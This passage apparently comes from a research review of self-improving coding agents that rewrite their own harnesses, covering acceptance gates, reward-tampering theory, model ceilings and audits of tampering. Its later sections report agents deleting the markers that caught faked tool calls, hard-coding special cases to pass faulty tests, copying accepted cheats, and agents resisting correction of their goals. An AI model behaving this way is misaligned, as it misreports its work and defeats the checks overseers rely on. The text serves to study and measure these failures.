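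| Gate | Accepted edits that were not improvements | Improving edits that the gate accepted | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |
| SGM-H | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| SGM-B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Gates that made fewer bad acceptances also rejected far more good edits. The SGM gates avoided mistakes by accepting almost nothing. The last column is less favourable to the second view. Almost half of the greedy gate's acceptances were not improvements, yet it finished only about one point behind TRUST. Many of those mistakes must have been small, or later edits made up for them. The result covers only 30 rounds and measures only scores on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm it would do to accept an edit that corrupts the evaluator.

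The SGM gates come from Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, who replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test. Their method keeps the chance of ever accepting a non-improvement below a chosen level δ. One way to do so is to allow the k-th test an error probability of

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These allowances add up to at most δ however long the run lasts, but each test has to be stricter than the one before. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sample size sufficient for one standard test. With δ at 5%, the tenth test would need about 13,000 paired task runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gain. Better tests can work with fewer runs, but the Darwin Gödel Machine never evaluated an agent on more than 200 SWE-bench tasks. The guarantee also requires that candidates cannot rewrite the evaluator, the test itself or the record of how much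 error allowance remains, and it does not ensure that the system will find any improvements.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe from their features. If the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap, a classifier can accept fewer unsafe changes only by accepting fewer safe ones. For example, if safe and unsafe changes differ on average by one standard deviation, a classifier that accepts one in a million unsafe changes can accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. A gate that proves each accepted change safe is not subject to this limit. Scrivens's theorems concern continuous changes to a model's weights, so they apply to edits of harness code only by analogy.

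### Which agents would keep their goals

A gate's errors matter more if the agent has a reason to propose bad edits. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that can change its own goals or decision rule at any time. They find that a perfectly rational agent may or may not use this ability to abandon its goals, depending on how it evaluates the future.

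| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change will affect its later choices? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Makes no difference | Adopts goals that are always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its current goals | No | Is indifferent to changes and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its current goals | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

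Their example is a chess program that receives a reward for winning and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent that discounts each later step by a factor of γ would value this change at 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value, whatever happens on the board. A realistic agent foresees that its later self would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. That is a bad outcome by its current goals, so it leaves the utility function alone.

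The result for realistic agents rests on strong assumptions. The agent must choose optimally from the start and know what each modification will do. Its goals and its beliefs about the world must not depend on the modifications themselves. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the first of these matters a great deal. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, its worst-case loss after t steps is

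min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss reaches its maximum, everything the agent could have achieved, after about 67 steps. Mistaken beliefs alone do not compound this way, as long as the agent still chooses optimally given those beliefs. Goal preservation is also a drawback when the original goals are wrong, because a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct them.

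An outer loop makes the hedonistic agent's mistake if it scores each candidate with the candidate's own scoring script. In the invented example, an edit made the agent's script stop counting unfinished tasks. The old script would have given the agent 46% both before and after that edit, so a gate that requires a higher score would have rejected the edit. Using the script from before the edit is an easy precaution and follows the same principle as the Gödel machine's rule for changing its utility function.

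This precaution does not protect against false information fed to an unchanged script. The theorem for realistic agents has the same gap. Everitt and colleagues point out that it does not rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

### Gaming a reward and altering it

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes gaming a reward from tampering with the process that produces it. An agent games a reward when it exploits a badly specified reward function without changing the function or its inputs. A coding agent might do this by hard-coding the answers that pass the tests instead of fixing the bug.

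In their example of tampering, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function at first rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user's square would correct the function, but the agent can earn more by avoiding the user and stepping on a tile that makes diamonds count as plus one too. This is tampering with the reward function, as when a coding agent edits its scoring script. In a variant, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. This is tampering with the function's input, as when a coding agent forges a results file that an untouched script reads.

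These failures need different remedies. An agent that judges all future outcomes by its current reward function gains nothing by switching to one that is easier to satisfy. But if it foresees how a change to the function would affect its later choices, it may try to prevent the change, and blocking the designers' corrections is itself a form of tampering. In the example, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later choices has no incentive to influence the function. These results hold if the function has no direct effect on the world, carries no information about how the world will develop, and rewards only states of the world. Rewards based on the agent's whole history, or on its beliefs about the world, can deal with false inputs. Neither approach stops gaming, because the designers still have to specify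 a good reward.

Everitt and colleagues also doubt the first view's main remedy. They do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences, but they did not test this. Their analysis also assumes an agent that plans to maximise its reward, which may not describe a language model editing its harness. However, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring versions can favour tampering even if no version planned it.

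### How far the argument reaches

The theorems show that no automatic gate can be right about every possible edit, but not how often a gate will be wrong about the edits it actually sees. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle arises in adversarial cases, not typical ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a self-editing agent doesn't produce random programs. It studies its failures and proposes changes meant to raise the score, and the loop keeps the ones that do. This process is more likely than chance to find edits that the gate misjudges.

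A gate can be sound (it accepts only improvements) or complete (it accepts every improvement), but not both. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful sound gate accepts an edit only if it comes with a proof that a simple program can check. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. A program could list every edit the gate would accept, but no program can list every improvement without also listing edits that aren't improvements.

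Builders therefore have to choose whether they would rather accept some bad edits or reject some good ones, and the right choice depends on the edit. If a new file viewer is worse than the old one, builders can easily restore the old one from an archive, so wrongly accepting the new one does little harm. A bad edit to the scoring code can spoil every later decision, so it makes sense to reject good edits of that kind to keep out a bad one.

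The theorems cover only gates that are programs, so they don't apply to human reviewers. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But the theorems don't show that people judge edits well. A reviewer can miss two harmful lines in a long change, and one who approves an edit because its score went up adds no check beyond the automated gate.

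## Third view: harness edits are limited by the model underneath

On the third view, edits can bring out ability that a poor harness hides, but after that the agent will improve little until someone changes the model. The first two views assume instead that self-editing will keep producing changes worth judging. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's scores fit the third view, since they peaked at 53% and finished at 51%. If this view holds in general, neither runaway improvement nor runaway harm is likely while the model's weights stay fixed.

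Part of the claim is true by definition. Let J(θ, h) be the true score of a model with weights θ in harness h, and let C(θ) be the highest score that any harness could give that model. Then in every round

J(θ, hₜ) ≤ C(θ).

The inequality does not determine how high C(θ) is. A harness is a program, so in principle it could contain a complete solution to a problem that the model cannot solve, or call a stronger model. This view therefore depends on an empirical claim that the edits models find in practice soon use up most of the available gain and rarely let the model solve new problems.

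A better harness may bring out a lot of ability that a model already has. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the 29.4 points for the choice of model. This is compatible with the model setting a limit on scores, because a bad harness can keep them far below that limit.

The argument is weaker for harm than for gains in capability. An agent near the limit of its model cannot become much more capable by editing its harness, but replacing a computed accuracy with 1.0 takes two lines of code and very little ability. An edit can also give the agent access to new files or accounts without making the model better at reasoning.

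### Released ability and new ability

One way to look for the ceiling is to give an agent many attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@k is the average of this chance over a set of tasks. A task with p = 5% has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. An edit that raises p to 50% makes a single attempt ten times as likely to succeed but hardly changes pass@64. But if p was zero, even a small increase can raise pass@64 a lot.

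Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion*, used this difference to separate more reliable success on tasks a model could already solve from success on new ones. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite harnesses for weaker models. On 100 tasks that asked for the criminal charges in a legal case, single-attempt success rose by 25.1 points. The old harness had solved 53 of the tasks at least once in 64 attempts. The new one solved 49 of those and 7 others, and the 49 accounted for 21.0 of the 25.1 points. Most of the gain therefore came from tasks the model had already solved at least once with the old harness.

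The new harnesses helped less with hard questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the best one raised an 8-billion-parameter model's coverage of hard questions in 128 attempts from 70.7% to 73.2%. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 78.0% with the old harness. Kim and colleagues then repeated the search with more weight on hard questions. Single-attempt success rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%.

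Results were better on AppWorld, where the agent learns from what happens as it acts. Coverage of hard tasks rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. Harness edits can help an agent solve more tasks when they change what information it finds. In one HotpotQA example, the old harness repeated the question in its second search, so it never found a page about a film producer in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for a name it had just found, reached the page in 125 of its attempts and answered correctly in 122. The model could read the page all along, so a model may be capable of a task even if it fails 128 times in one harness.

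### More attempts under another name

Searching for a better harness means running the same tasks many times, and repeated attempts raise scores even when the harness stays the same. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two with a budget of five rounds or attempts each. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89-task benchmark, and started with a harness that had only a command shell. These are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

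| Use of the budget | Score without access to tests | Tasks solved at least once, with access to tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness revised across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In both settings, revising a shared harness did worse than retrying. The comparison is somewhat unfair to harness editing, because a finished harness can help with new tasks with little extra computation, while retrying takes several attempts on every task. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the harness helped with new tasks, using 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose a version and 34 for the final test. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% with both the original and the revised harness.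 Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

Five rounds is a short search, and with only 34 tasks, a gain of a few points could easily go undetected. Self-Harness, by contrast, improved all nine of its combinations on tasks that the proposing model never saw, although its gate used the scores on those tasks. The null result is a good reason to demand this kind of comparison elsewhere, but it doesn't show that harness editing never generalises.

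Some harness edits simply give the model more attempts. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) shows one run in which Claude Opus 5 improved a harness for answering questions about documents. The model's last three changes raised the number of parallel attempts from three to four, then five, then six. Such edits can be useful, but a fair test should give the old harness the same amount of computation.

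Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found a clear exception. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules an agent must discover, they let agents revise their memory, tools and written procedures while playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it could change only how it played. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive screens. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100.

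These edits show that a fixed model can gain a lot from a better harness when the task is unfamiliar and gives detailed feedback. They don't show that the agents became better in general, because they adapted a harness to each game. Terminal-Bench may have been a poor benchmark for detecting gains from harness edits, since a shell and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

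### Edits that fit only their own tasks

A search that keeps reusing the same tasks can also overfit to them. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *RRSI* with a method called Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement. The agent may edit any part of its harness, but the method limits how many changes it can make at once and which ones are kept.

The number of separate edits allowed in a proposal falls over the run. In round t of T, the limit is

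bₜ = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T)),

adjusted to a whole number. With limits of five and one, for example, a proposal could combine five edits at the start, three halfway through and one at the end. Smaller proposals make it easier to tell which edit caused a change in the score. The system also keeps a record of failed ideas so that the proposing model does not spend its budget on them again.

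Before any test run, a second model rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. A surviving candidate must score no lower than the best score so far minus δ, the amount by which scores vary when nothing has changed. If it improves on the current harness by more than δ, it must also satisfy

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS,

where ΔC is the relative increase in the text the model processes and ΔS is the gain in score. Larger gains can therefore justify higher costs. Finally, the system marks components for deletion if recent changes to them have produced no gain.

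Xia and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to do the tasks and to propose the edits. In one experiment the search used 120 legal tasks. They then tested the harness on 40 other legal tasks and on three outside benchmarks of office and professional work:

| Harness | Tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Average on outside benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
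| Unrestricted search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Restricted search | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted search produced the best score on its own tasks but almost no improvement outside them, and it more than doubled the amount of text processed. Four earlier methods also gained little or nothing outside their own tasks, where their average scores ranged from 1.7 points below the starting harness to 0.9 above it.

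The restricted method raised scores on all five outside benchmarks in the study, by 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 4.7 on JobBench. Its largest gain on tasks used in the search was 14.1 points, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but that harness added only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The experiments support the claim that much reported progress is overfitting. They also show that a careful search can find smaller improvements that carry over to other benchmarks, with the model unchanged.

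*HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build a harness from scratch and then improve it. The improvements were unstable and carried over only partly to held-out tasks. They also depended heavily on which model ran the harness.

### The model that edits and the model that works

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately varied the model that writes harness edits and the model that uses them. They tested seven models as editors and six as workers on SWE-bench Verified and two benchmarks of tool use and written procedures. The choice of editor mattered little. Average gains from the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and the smallest editor, Qwen3.5-9B, beat Claude Opus 4.6 on one of them.

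The choice of worker mattered much more. These are the SWE-bench Verified results, with each worker's largest gain from any of three editors:

| Model doing the tasks | Score before edits | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

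The strong models had less room to improve, while the weakest had plenty but couldn't use the help. On the benchmark of written procedures, Qwen3-32B loaded a procedure in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it loaded one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. The pattern is less clear on that benchmark, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most. But on all three benchmarks, the strongest worker with its worst editor beat the weakest worker with its best editor by at least 18.6 points.

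Ursekar and colleagues found that the gains from editing a harness depend heavily on which model does the editing. In their benchmark, a model edits the harness of a different, fixed model and submits one final version, which a server scores on hidden tasks. They tested five successive releases each of Claude and GPT as editors, covering November 2025 to July 2026. In each series, the newest release produced clearly larger gains than the oldest.

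The difference probably comes from what the editors could change. Lin and colleagues allowed edits to written procedures and, on one benchmark, to prompts and memory. Ursekar and colleagues let the editor rewrite nearly all the code, which gives a stronger programmer more ways to outperform a weaker one. Their result is evidence that editors have not yet reached a ceiling, because newer editors got more out of the same fixed models.

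Their tests with better starting harnesses are more favourable to the third view. They measured gain as a share of the room left for improvement:

g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

On Terminal-Bench, the average gain was 0.309 when editing began with a stub that scored zero, 0.132 with a simple harness that scored 24.1%, and 0.019 with an established open-source harness that scored 38.0%. In the last case, the editors added about 1.2 percentage points. Gains declined similarly on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Large gains from a deliberately simple starting agent, such as the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, are therefore a poor guide to how much self-editing would improve a mature product.

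Better harnesses did not reliably make models better at editing either. Ursekar and colleagues ran each editing model in its developer's own harness and in two shared ones, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, which has about 100 lines of code. Across 20 pairings of model and task, the developers' harnesses won 10 and lost 10 against OpenCode, and won 6, lost 13 and tied one against mini-swe-agent. Newer models did edit better, so progress in editing seems to have come mainly from the models. This casts doubt on the idea that an agent can keep getting better at self-improvement by rewriting its harness.

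### Good agents and good ancestors

Runaway improvement needs gains that make later gains larger. Suppose the first round adds g points and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total approaches

g / (1 − r).

With g = 10 and r = 0.6, the agent's total gain never exceeds 25 points, however long it runs. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last until the agent nears its ceiling. Measuring r directly takes a lot of compute, so systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use the benchmark score as a guide and assume that a better coding agent will produce better descendants.

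Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak connection. They define an agent's long-term value as the expected score of the best agent in its clade (the agent and all its descendants) at the end of the search. The two earlier systems chose parents using measures based on benchmark scores, and those measures had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with long-term value. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

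The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which appeared earlier under its initials HGM, estimates long-term value from the whole clade:

successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade).

Suppose every agent attempts 20 tasks. Agent X solves 10 and each of its three children solves 9, so its clade (X and its children) has 37 successes in 80 attempts, or 46%. Agent Y solves 8 and each of its three children solves 11, so its clade has 41 successes, or 51%. A system that compares only the parents' scores would choose X, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour Y because it compares clades. Its clade-based estimate had correlations of 0.63 to 0.78 with long-term value.

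This matters for compounding because an agent can get better at benchmark tasks without becoming a better source of future agents. The weak correlation doesn't rule out compounding, since scores from small samples of tasks are noisy, which weakens any correlation, and an agent that already scores well leaves its descendants less room to improve. Some lineages were more productive than others, and selecting for them worked. With GPT-5-mini, the new system reached 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.3% and 50.0% for the two earlier ones, and used less computing time. But choosing good ancestors from a varied archive is different from having each generation improve faster than the last.

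### When the model changes too

The main reply to the third view is that all these results hold the weights fixed, while AI developers change them. An agent with a better harness can help write training code, run experiments or prepare data for the next model. θ then changes as well as h, and the ceiling C(θ) changes with θ. Researchers have begun to test parts of this wider loop. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), for example, measures how well agents choose training data to improve language models in several fields at once.

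There is evidence that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Both figures are uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment tracks benchmark scores for successive models, not harness editing, so it can't show whether agents that rewrite their own harnesses contributed. But if models are improving this quickly, a ceiling found for one fixed model may not hold for its successors for long.

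### What would settle the question

The most direct test would measure whether later versions of an agent find better edits for the same amount of computation. Researchers could take the versions from rounds 0, 20, 40 and 60 of a long run, have each improve the same fresh harness with the same base model and budget, and score the results on hidden tasks. A fresh harness is needed because a late version's own harness may have so few faults left that even a good editor could improve it only slightly.

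If gains per unit of computation rise from version to version, self-editing improves the ability to self-edit. If they stay flat, the agents are accumulating useful changes without getting better at finding them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor is early, weak evidence for the first outcome.

The test should also run the original harness with extra attempts that use an equal amount of compute, and it should report pass@k on hard tasks to distinguish solving new tasks from solving the same tasks more reliably. Repeating it with each new base model would show whether the limit on what harness edits can achieve rises as models improve. HarnessOpt-Bench already provides fixed starting harnesses, hidden tasks and limits on evaluation. Researchers would need to enter successive versions of one agent instead of successive models, and to cap the editor's compute, which the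 benchmark currently leaves unlimited.

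## How often agents interfere with their own tests and records

When its prompt grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a shell command and a plausible result as ordinary text, without calling the shell. In one log it described six passing tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues targeted this fault in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents edited their own code as in the main experiment, but earned points for preventing false claims of tool use.

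The harness wrote special markers into its log whenever the model really used a tool. A checking function searched for those markers in the model's own text, where they meant that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task it could earn one point for a log without imitations and then a second for using tools in every call to the model, so the highest possible average was 2. Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the checking function during self-modification, because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the function.

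The run lasted 150 rounds. One version, node 96, scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved tool-use logging and then tried several fixes, such as deleting a tool result from the output if the harness had no record of the call. Another version, node 114, reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, the second of which removed the markers. The new code still logged each tool's name, input and result, but in a different format, and a comment described the change as a move to structured records. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checking function no longer had any markers to find.

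The edit could have been meant as tidying, and the code doesn't show whether the agent was trying to escape detection. Either way, the agent broke an explicit instruction. Hiding the checking function was not enough to protect the check, because the agent could still edit the code that wrote the log. A loop that selects versions by score would rank node 114 above node 96, even though only node 96 had made progress on the fault.

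Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term "harness tampering", looked for such edits in the published records of five systems to see how common they were.

### Where an edit acts and what it breaks

Wang and colleagues describe each case by the operation that goes wrong and the obligation the edit breaks. The five operations are execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation. Propagation supplies versions, records or memory to later rounds.

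There are seven obligations. The examples below are illustrations, apart from the fixed accuracy of 1.0, which is the paper's own:

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | A score for fixing bugs counts every patch that runs |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it stands for | The harness saves an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the tests found |
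| Procedural integrity | An edit respects the procedure for a calculation or decision | The gate skips a required second run |
| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | The agent reads the held-out tasks |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their required contents | The agent rewrites a protected test |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version, run and source | The harness saves a parent's score under its child's name |
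| Completeness | Everything required is present when a judgment is made | Unfinished tasks drop out of the average |

The removal of the markers would probably count as a breach of protected artifact integrity in recording, since the instructions protected the markers.

Neither label depends on the agent's intent or on whether the edit helped the new version, so an auditor can assign labels by comparing the code before and after the edit. Because "tampering" also covers careless rewrites that lose some results, and even faulty edits that lower the score, the rate of tampering does not measure how often agents cheat.

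### How well the auditors did

Real harness changes have no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues planted edits whose status they knew. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows of model calls. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote one to five pairs of edits into each change. The two edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor could not succeed just by recognising the model's style.

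In one test, the auditor judged a marked piece of code, where guessing would be right about half the time. In a harder test it had to find the bad edits itself in the full change. These are some of the results, with about 1,800 samples in each test:

| Auditor | Correct on marked code | Bad edits found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
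| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The trained Qwen model found most of the bad edits by flagging almost everything. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Luna to audit the real runs because it was accurate for its price. Luna was much worse at naming the kind of breach than at detecting bad edits. In the harder test, it named the right operation for 40.2% of the bad edits and the right obligation for 46.0%, counting the edits it missed as errors.

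### What the audit found in recorded runs

The audit covered the main runs that each system's developers had released. Besides the three systems above, it included ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs new agents, and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne's agents can change their workspace and shared settings, although the system does not evolve its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings in final best agents |
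|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | No usable record of ancestry |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues traced the best agent's ancestors and counted the findings introduced along the way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still in the final agents' ancestry after 80 to 100 iterations. The shorter runs, of up to 20 iterations, accumulated few findings, and some of AFlow's final agents had none.

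These figures show that selection did not remove every flagged edit, but not that it favoured them. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 1.18 findings per iteration, so a lineage of three edits would collect about 3.5 at that rate. If the best agents' lineages contained more than three edits, they accumulated findings more slowly than the run as a whole. For HyperAgents, the equivalent threshold is between five and six edits. A fair test would compare the best agent's lineage with other lineages of the same length.

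The kinds of findings also differed between systems. In HyperAgents, 59% concerned evaluation, while in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned recording. The second figure fits with agents that could certainly edit their own logging but perhaps not the benchmark's scoring code. These breakdowns are less reliable than the totals because Luna has a weak record at naming breaches.

### How many findings are real

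Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless planted edits, and a recorded iteration may contain many separate edits. As an illustration, suppose that an iteration has ten harmless edits and that Luna has an independent 6.3% chance of flagging each one. The chance of at least one false finding is

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ = 48%.

Almost half of all clean iterations would then count as tampered. If π is the true share of tampered iterations, f the share of clean iterations that Luna flags, and s the share of tampered iterations that it flags, then

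observed rate = π × s + (1 − π) × f,

which gives

π = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

If each tampered iteration has one bad edit and nine harmless ones, s is 86%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's observed 63.1% corresponds to a true rate of about 40%. If every iteration has one edit, f is 6.3%, s is 74.9%, and the true rate is about 83%. The same audit result is therefore consistent with very different true rates, depending on how many edits an iteration contains.

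The assumption of ten edits per iteration can't be right everywhere. It implies that Luna would flag 48% of iterations even if all were clean, yet Luna flagged only 18.3% of AFlow's. Either AFlow makes fewer edits per iteration, or Luna flags ordinary harmless edits less often than planted harmless ones. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each planted harmless edit to resemble a bad one. But real breaches may be harder to spot than planted breaches, so Luna could be missing more than a quarter of them.

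False findings could also explain much of the persistence result. If 6.3% of harmless changes are wrongly flagged, a lineage of eight edits with ten harmless changes each would collect about five false findings on average, close to the HyperAgents figure. This is also only an illustration, but it shows why counts over a long lineage need more checking than single findings.

Even a person can find it hard to tell whether an edit is a breach. *The Verification Horizon (2026)* describes an agent reasoning about code that can skip end-to-end tests under certain conditions. Such a change can reduce test coverage, but it can also be a legitimate way to keep incompatible tests from running.

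Wang and colleagues manually reviewed part of the planted dataset and a sample of Luna's findings in real runs, but they leave the details to supplementary materials. The headline rates are not corrected for false findings. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and so estimated how many cases the monitor missed. AISI treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds.

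A better estimate of the true rate would need a random sample of iterations, including ones Luna did not flag. Two reviewers could label them independently without seeing Luna's results. With 200 iterations from one system, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points at most. For each confirmed breach, researchers could undo the edit and rerun both versions with a scoring program the agent has never been able to change. That would measure how much of the agent's apparent improvement was false, which matters more to the dispute between the first two views than the number of breaches does.

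*Infinity Machine (2026)* describes a self-improving research agent and gives a rare count of false gains. Of 39 runs that beat their parent's score, eight (about a fifth) owed the gain wholly or partly to a fault in the scorer that the developers later fixed. This shows how often a loop can reward something other than better work, but it is not a rate of tampering, because the scorer was faulty to begin with.

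### Gaming tests during ordinary tasks

Researchers have better evidence on how often agents game tests during ordinary coding tasks, because they can build tasks that reveal it. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) reported that gaming could escalate from simple forms to tampering with the reward itself. The paper studied an earlier generation of models and does not give a rate for today's.

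*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured cheating on programming tasks with deliberately wrong or contradictory tests, which the agents were allowed to edit. No correct solution could pass, so every pass meant the agent had cheated. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). Half the tasks had contradictory tests, and no agent passed any of these. On the other half, where one expected answer was wrong, Sonnet passed 43%.

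Every cheat was a special case in the solution, such as a line that returned the wrong answer for one input. None of the agents left an edited test behind or tampered with the harness. In a separate pilot of 40 runs, Sonnet could edit its own transcript but never did. These results are evidence that current coding agents don't routinely interfere with their tests and records. But an agent solving a programming problem has no reason to open its own logging code, whereas a self-editing agent may be changing that code as part of its job.

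Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced cheating. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times without a warning, 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and once when told not to write special cases for tests. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case after all 55 cheats in the main study. Sonnet and Opus, which accounted for 52 of those cheats, had never mentioned it in the text they wrote during the task. The agents seem to have been trying to pass the tests more than to deceive anyone, but a user who saw only the result would still have been misled.

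Knowledge of earlier work also changes how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), each programming problem had one faulty test, and the instructions forbade agents from writing code to pass it. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

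Vaid's result is relevant to self-editing agents, though Vaid did not study them. Some systems, such as the Mendel Gödel Machine, show agents the successful runs of other lineages. If one of those runs succeeded by cheating, seeing that it was accepted might encourage the next agent to cheat too. A low cheating rate measured in an agent working alone may therefore underestimate how often the same agent would cheat in an archive.

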